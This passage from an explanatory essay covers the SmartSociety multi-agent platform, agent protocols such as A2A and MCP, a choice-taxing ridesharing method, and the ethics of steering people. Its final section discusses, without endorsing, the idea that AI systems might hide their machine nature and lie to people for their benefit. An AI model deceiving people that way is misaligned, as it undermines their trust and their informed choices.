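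In the extended version, *A Programming Model for Hybrid Collaborative Adaptive Systems*, which appeared online in 2017, Scekic, Schiavinotto and colleagues measured how much code the programming model saved. Project partners had already written a ridesharing application and a question-answering application in plain Java on the same platform. The model reduced the ridesharing code from about 40,000 lines to fewer than 1,000, and the question-answering code from about 3,500 to fewer than 500.

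These are large reductions, but much of the work had moved into a library the project wrote for such cases. A developer with an unusual task would have to write more code. The comparison is also weak evidence about whether multi-agent methods work better than ordinary ones, since both versions used SmartSociety's components.

The extended paper gives a clearer limit on scale. The designers aimed for "neighborhood-scale" collectives of up to roughly 1,000 participants. Messaging was fast enough for that, but the algorithms that continually compose and negotiate plans were practical only up to about 100 participants, a size at which they took around half an hour. Scekic and colleagues cite *SmartOrch*, by Rovatsos, Diochnos and colleagues (2017), for this evaluation.

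Half an hour is much longer than the roughly two minutes that 120 agents needed in 2015. The earlier agents were split into groups of at most 12, which may explain much of the difference. The first version of the programming model generated every possible plan. Its designers admitted that this was inefficient and called that version a proof of concept.

Scekic and colleagues answered that most collectives in their pilots in Israel and Italy had fewer than 100 members, and that people usually take hours over complex tasks anyway. That is a fair defence for commuters who book the evening before, but not for a passenger who wants to leave in ten minutes. That scale is also far below the systems with millions of users that Rovatsos had in mind in 2014.

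### Protocols for AI agents since 2025

Newer protocols also let agents exchange work over the Web. One, Agent2Agent (A2A), appeared in 2025 and reached version 1.0 in March 2026. It lets an AI agent find another and delegate a task to it, even if different companies built them. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports backing from more than 150 organisations and use in supply chains, finance and mobile platforms. A month later, Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, wrote that usage was still low and that most advanced multi-agent work took place on a single machine. Both can be right, because a company can support a standard long before its customers use it much.

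A2A shares several features with the 2015 design. An agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its abilities, much as a peer in the team task protocol advertises that it can drive. A2A Protocol's 2025 specification requires agents to communicate over HTTP or its encrypted form. Dougherty explains that an agent can answer a message directly or return a task that continues after the first response, and that identifiers connect the related calls. The 2015 design makes such connections through links between stored messages.

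The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and databases, has changed in similar ways. By default, a program that calls a tool through MCP has to wait for the result. Agentic AI Foundation's *Handle Long-Running MCP Tool Calls with the Tasks Extension* describes an extension that lets the program check on a long job later or cancel it. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* reports that the July 2026 version is stateless and no longer needs an opening exchange to set up a session. Rovatsos and colleagues likewise avoided any "standing line of communication". Anyone who follows ordinary Web practice might arrive at the same features, so these resemblances are not evidence that SmartSociety influenced the newer protocols.

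A2A differs more in what its users can do with a message. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists operations for sending messages, for retrieving, listing and cancelling tasks, and for reading an agent card. It lists none for editing or deleting a single message, so a passenger could not rewrite a proposal as B could in the ridesharing case. The specification also lets agents keep their internal plans private, which matters when competing companies own the agents.

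Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, found other gaps when they moved three agents behind A2A. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking or enough provenance for a second person to check an answer, but the engineers would choose it again.

The bigger difference for a shared ride is that A2A has no standard task state meaning that four people have all agreed to the same plan. VIPS's *A2A Task Handoff* lists the standard states as submitted, working, input-required, completed, failed and canceled, which describe one agent doing a job for another. A developer could still build SmartShare on A2A by opening a task with each traveller's agent, asking for an answer, and cancelling the rest if anybody refused. But the orchestrator would again have to track a separate conversation with every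 traveller, and the developer would have to write the rule that nobody sets off until everyone has agreed.

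## Who decides when a system steers a group of people?

A shared ride goes ahead only if everyone in the car picks it, so a service that offers people several good rides may end up with none going ahead. If three passengers each pick at random from the same seven plans, without talking to each other, the chance that they all pick the same one is 1 in 49. The service could instead assign everyone a ride, but then passengers can't choose between rides, and one who dislikes hers may take the train.

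In *Diversity-Aware Recommendation for Human Collectives* (2016), Andreadis, Ceppi, Rovatsos and Subramanian Ramamoorthy, also at Edinburgh, tried something in between. Their method shows people several rides and puts a "tax" on all but one, a penalty that lowers the value of a ride to the person who picks it. The taxes are meant to coordinate the choices of users, who never communicate with each other.

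### Three optimisations

The method works with complete plans, each of which allocates passengers to cars. Passenger i gets a utility uᵢ(x) from plan x, a number that falls as the driver's pick-up and drop-off points get further from the ones she asked for. The system has a utility of its own:

Uₛ(x) = w₁ · (sum of passengers' utilities) + w₂ · (number of passengers with a seat) + w₃ · (number of drivers)

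The first optimisation finds the plan with the highest Uₛ and records that value as V*. Some requirements are fixed. No car can take more people than it has seats, pick-up times can differ only by a set amount, and a passenger can insist on a smoke-free car or refuse to travel with a particular person.

Next, the service favours the fairest plan among those with Uₛ(x) ≥ d·V*, where d is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. Andreadis and colleagues measure unfairness by adding up the differences in utility between every pair of passengers. Suppose that only passengers' utilities count, and that the best available plan gives three passengers utilities of 9, 6 and 3, while another gives them 6, 5 and 5. The first plan has a total utility of 18 and an unfairness of 12, and the second has a total of 16 and an unfairness of 2. Setting d = 0.75 would require a total of at least 13.5,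 so the service would favour the second plan. At d = 1 it would have to favour the first. Without any minimum, it could favour a plan that gave everyone a utility of 1, because that plan would count as perfectly fair.

The third optimisation runs once for each remaining option. Each run finds a plan that differs from the earlier ones and is worth at least d·V* to the system, and sets the taxes at the same time. Only passengers with a seat in the favoured plan face a tax. A passenger without a seat in that plan pays nothing extra for the alternatives, but this may not help her much, because her ride can depend on people whom the service has taxed for choosing it.

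### How large the tax has to be

The size of the tax depends on how people choose. Suppose the favoured ride is worth 6 to a passenger and another ride is worth 8. If she nearly always takes the ride worth most to her, a tax just over 2 is enough, because it brings the other ride below 6. Andreadis and colleagues call this model "constant noise", because she also has a small, fixed chance of picking each of the other options.

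They also tried a rule under which she picks each ride with a probability proportional to its utility. They call it "logit", although the standard logit model uses exponentials of the utilities. Without a tax, the favoured ride has a 6/(6 + 8) chance, or about 43%. A tax of 4 on the other ride lowers its utility from 8 to 4 and raises the favoured ride's chance to 6/(6 + 4), or 60%. An 80% chance would require a tax of 6.5, which would leave the other ride with a utility of 1.5.

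The printed formula for proportional choice can leave a passenger who sees seven rides with a real chance of choosing only two of them. The program adds the alternatives one at a time, and each time requires the favoured ride to keep its target probability, given the taxes already in place. If the first alternative has brought that probability down to exactly 60%, a further one with remaining utility v needs 6/(6 + 4 + v) ≥ 0.6, which holds only if v is zero or less. A designer could start with a higher target and lower it as the list grows, but the paper describes no such step.

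### Does choice cost the group anything?

Andreadis and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups of 10 or 20 users, of whom 20%, 30% or 40% were drivers. They drew locations, pick-up times and smoking preferences at random, and set d to 0.5, 0.75 or 1. For proportional choice, they gave the favoured plan a target of 60% or 80%. They generated seven plans where possible and ran each configuration 100 times. They counted a ride only if everyone in it had chosen it, and subtracted any taxes before scoring the result.

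They first compared the taxed menu with seven untaxed plans that aimed for the highest system utility. Under constant noise with d = 1, the taxed menu did slightly better on system utility and on the number of people who got a ride. Lower values of d gave fairer results but lower system utility. Under proportional choice, the taxes helped much more, except with the 60% target and d = 0.5, where the taxed menu did slightly worse. The untaxed menu was fairer under proportional choice when d was 1, but only because so many of its users got no ride and were equal at zero.

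The paper's boldest claim is that users can have a choice "at no loss to the system". To test it, Andreadis and colleagues compared their menu with a service that assigns only the plan with the highest system utility. Passengers could refuse any ride worth less to them than a threshold unknown to the service.

The claim holds for only some of the results. Under proportional choice with d = 1, the menu did as well as the single plan. Under constant noise, the menu produced lower system utility than the single plan, but a fairer outcome. This is probably because a tax under constant noise can change which ride a passenger likes best, but not how often she picks something else. Under proportional choice, a larger tax keeps making the favoured ride more likely.

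Even the favourable result may be partly due to taxes that removed passengers' choice. The paper does not make clear whether passengers compared the threshold with a ride's utility before or after tax. If after, a ride cut from 8 to 1.5 could have dropped off a passenger's list, leaving her with the favoured ride or none, much as if the service had assigned it.

### What power the passenger keeps

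Andreadis and colleagues say that their system leaves the power to decide with users. This seems partly right, since a passenger can still choose the other ride and accept the penalty, or refuse every ride. The researchers also insist on the smallest tax that will work, because an unlimited tax would leave people no real options and the service should not take more from them than it needs.

But even the smallest effective tax steers passengers toward the plan the service favours. If every passenger always took her best option, they would all pick that plan, and the result would be the same as if the service had assigned it. A passenger's choice affects the outcome only when she does something the service did not want, which the method is designed to make rare.

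The taxes also differ from person to person. Someone who values the alternative at 8 faces a tax of about 2, and someone who values it at 11 faces about 5, so the more people want a ride, the more they pay for it. A city's congestion charge steers drivers too, but its price is public and residents can vote against the council that set it.

SmartShare, the project's own ridesharing application, left more of the decision to the travellers, who could back out of a ride until everyone in it had confirmed. Reaching agreement this way takes time and may fail, which is the problem the taxes were meant to solve.

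The service also needs to know how much every passenger values every ride. If it estimates that the alternative is worth 8 to a passenger but the true figure is 10, a tax of just over 2 leaves that ride worth nearly 8 to her, and she still prefers it to the favoured one. Asking her may not help, since she could avoid the tax by claiming that the ride is worth only 5. Andreadis and colleagues left uncertain preferences to future work, along with tests of what happens when the method's assumptions are wrong. Their simulated passengers chose by the same rules that the service had used to calculate the taxes, whereas Rovatsos advised in 2014 that incentives be judged by how an actual population responds.

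### Consent, privacy and incentives on the platform

Rovatsos listed ethics, governance, stakeholder involvement, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety among the issues that social computation raises, but the 2014 paper gave them a single sentence and did not resolve them. He was a little more specific about reputation, which he thought might make a system safer when no program can check what people did. He also wanted any successful method to specify how it would show designers and users the ways it adapts. The 2016 method has no step that tells a passenger how the service arrived at her tax.

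The SmartSociety platform had firmer rules, at least as described in print. According to Scekic and colleagues, people know in advance their working conditions, how the platform will monitor and assess them, and what payment or penalty to expect. The platform asks each person for explicit approval before engaging them under a short-term contract.

It also limits what others can find out. A user can have a separate profile for each application, so that a ridesharing group sees her age range but a question-answering group does not. She can say when the platform may contact her and block particular people. Scekic and colleagues took these principles from the EU's 1995 data protection directive, including the one that an application should get only the data it needs for a stated purpose.

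The provenance service, one of two other components that work in the background, records who did what to each piece of data during negotiations and tasks. Other parts of the platform can query it about a person's reputation or who was responsible for something. Scekic and colleagues describe no similar access for the people in the records, though a driver with a poor reputation would presumably want it most.

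The incentive service analyses a person's past behaviour and suggests a way to keep them involved. In 2015 it could send personalised text messages, a design that drew on a study of volunteers at Zooniverse, a citizen science website. SmartShare used achievement badges and encouraging emails. These incentives are much milder than a tax, because anyone can ignore a badge without consequence. Ratings were harder to ignore because they affected SmartShare's matching. A passenger with bad ratings might find fewer rides on offer even if nobody had decided to penalise her.

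Scekic and colleagues acknowledged that incentives and reputation raise their own ethical problems. Their paper describes what the platform could do but gives no evidence on whether users understood the conditions they had approved.

### Who sets the goals?

In *Towards the Ethical Governance of Smart Society* (2014), Hartswood, Grimpe and other colleagues of Rovatsos on the project asked who would choose the system's goals and set its incentives, whether people would notice that it was steering them, and who would answer for any harm. The argument is theirs, though their chapter opens the book that Rovatsos co-edited.

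In the taxation method, the designer sets d and so decides how much total benefit the group should give up for a more equal result. The 2016 study does not cite the chapter or discuss whether users should have a say in this. Users could easily have one, because d is a single number with a fairly clear meaning, and a ridesharing service could let its members vote on it.

Hartswood and colleagues interviewed eight people who used ridesharing schemes, ran a focus group with young travellers, and spoke to police officers, consultants and others involved in "smart city" projects. Some women worried about accepting a lift at night, alone with a man they did not know. Travellers had their own ways of reducing the risk, such as phoning the driver first, keeping notes on drivers, or choosing daytime rides with other passengers.

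None of this affects the utilities in the 2016 study, which depend only on pick-up and drop-off points. The service could therefore tax a woman for choosing a full car and steer her towards a ride alone with a stranger whose route is closer. She could rule out only drivers she already knew about. Hartswood and colleagues saw that this kind of steering changes who is responsible. People who choose freely among lifts are responsible for their choice, but if the system has pushed them towards one and they come to harm, its designers may be liable.

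The interviews also suggest that ridesharers would dislike the taxes. Participants had settled on fixed prices for trips between particular places and thought anyone who asked for more was greedy. Hartswood and colleagues concluded that market-style incentives might suit such a group poorly. A personal tax seems likely to be even less popular, especially once two passengers in the same car compare what they paid.

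The chapter describes several ways of regulating a group, including incentives, and uses speed bumps to explain them. A bump is built into the road, and drivers slow down to avoid the jolt. Drivers also work out a good deal among themselves by watching and signalling to one another. Planners may add bumps when neighbours complain about speeding, and residents can campaign for or against them. Hartswood and colleagues thought any large system would need a mixture of all these methods. A system that relied on built-in controls and incentives, and left people little to work out for themselves, could become oppressive. They suggested giving designers a set of tools that would include discussion forums and voting as well as incentives.

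Their main example comes from a care home where carers wore sensors that registered each time they came within 1.5 metres of a resident. The carers were meant to use the data to reflect on how they divided their time. A developer proposed colour-coding the results from good to critical, but a consultant on the project objected that it was not their job to tell carers what was good or bad. Hartswood and colleagues also saw a danger that carers might try to get a good reading instead of giving good care. A project reviewer suggested selling the data to residents' relatives as a check on quality, which would have turned a private aid into surveillance.

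One of the nine or so carers in the trial did not want to wear a sensor, but her colleagues were all wearing theirs, and she gave in. The SmartSociety platform required explicit approval, and it would have recorded her as a willing participant. A traveller choosing a lift through an app is probably under less pressure than an employee at work, but the platform was also meant for paid work, where refusing may mean losing income.

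Hartswood and colleagues proposed that designers and participants repeatedly try out an arrangement, discuss how it is working and change it. They proposed this instead of a fixed set of rules because they expected some conflicts between values never to go away. They admitted that somebody still has to decide on the right procedure. They also had no working system to try the process on, because the large systems imagined in SmartSociety did not yet exist.

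### Rovatsos's later statements

After SmartSociety, Rovatsos worked more directly on these questions. His CV, *Prof Michael Rovatsos* (University of Edinburgh), lists a 2017 talk called "Making Smart Societies Fair", a 2019 talk on democratic self-regulation and a 2020 panel called "Is Consent Broken?". From 2022 to 2024 he was a co-investigator on Making Systems Answer, a project with a grant of about £560,000, and he co-wrote papers on "answerability" in systems made up of people and technology. In a January 2022 University of Edinburgh feature, he said that anyone who releases new technology has to make sure it is not harmful. BBC Radio 4 interviewed him in January 2025 for a programme on whether AI should have a "kill switch".

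Rovatsos came closest to the subject of steering in *We may not cooperate with friendly machines*, a 2019 commentary for *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In cooperative games, people are biased against AI systems even when those systems behave better than human players. He asked whether, given this bias, we should ever let AI systems hide what they are and lie to us for our own benefit.

The SmartSociety platform had already raised a mild version of this problem. Scekic and colleagues wanted to make the distinction between human and machine members "transparent", which in software engineering means that the rest of the system need not deal with it. This makes programs simpler to write, but someone who asks AskSmartSociety!, the project's question-answering application, about a restaurant may well care whether the reply came from a local or a search engine.

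Lying would go much further, and later evidence weakens the case for it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played economic games with either a person or an AI agent. They cooperated less with the AI, though not out of mistrust. They were, in the words of the article's full title, "keen to exploit benevolent AI". Hiding the machine would arguably spare people a mistake if they wrongly feared it, but it is harder to say that the lie benefits someone who understands the game and wants to take advantage of her partner, even if everyone else would gain from her cooperation.
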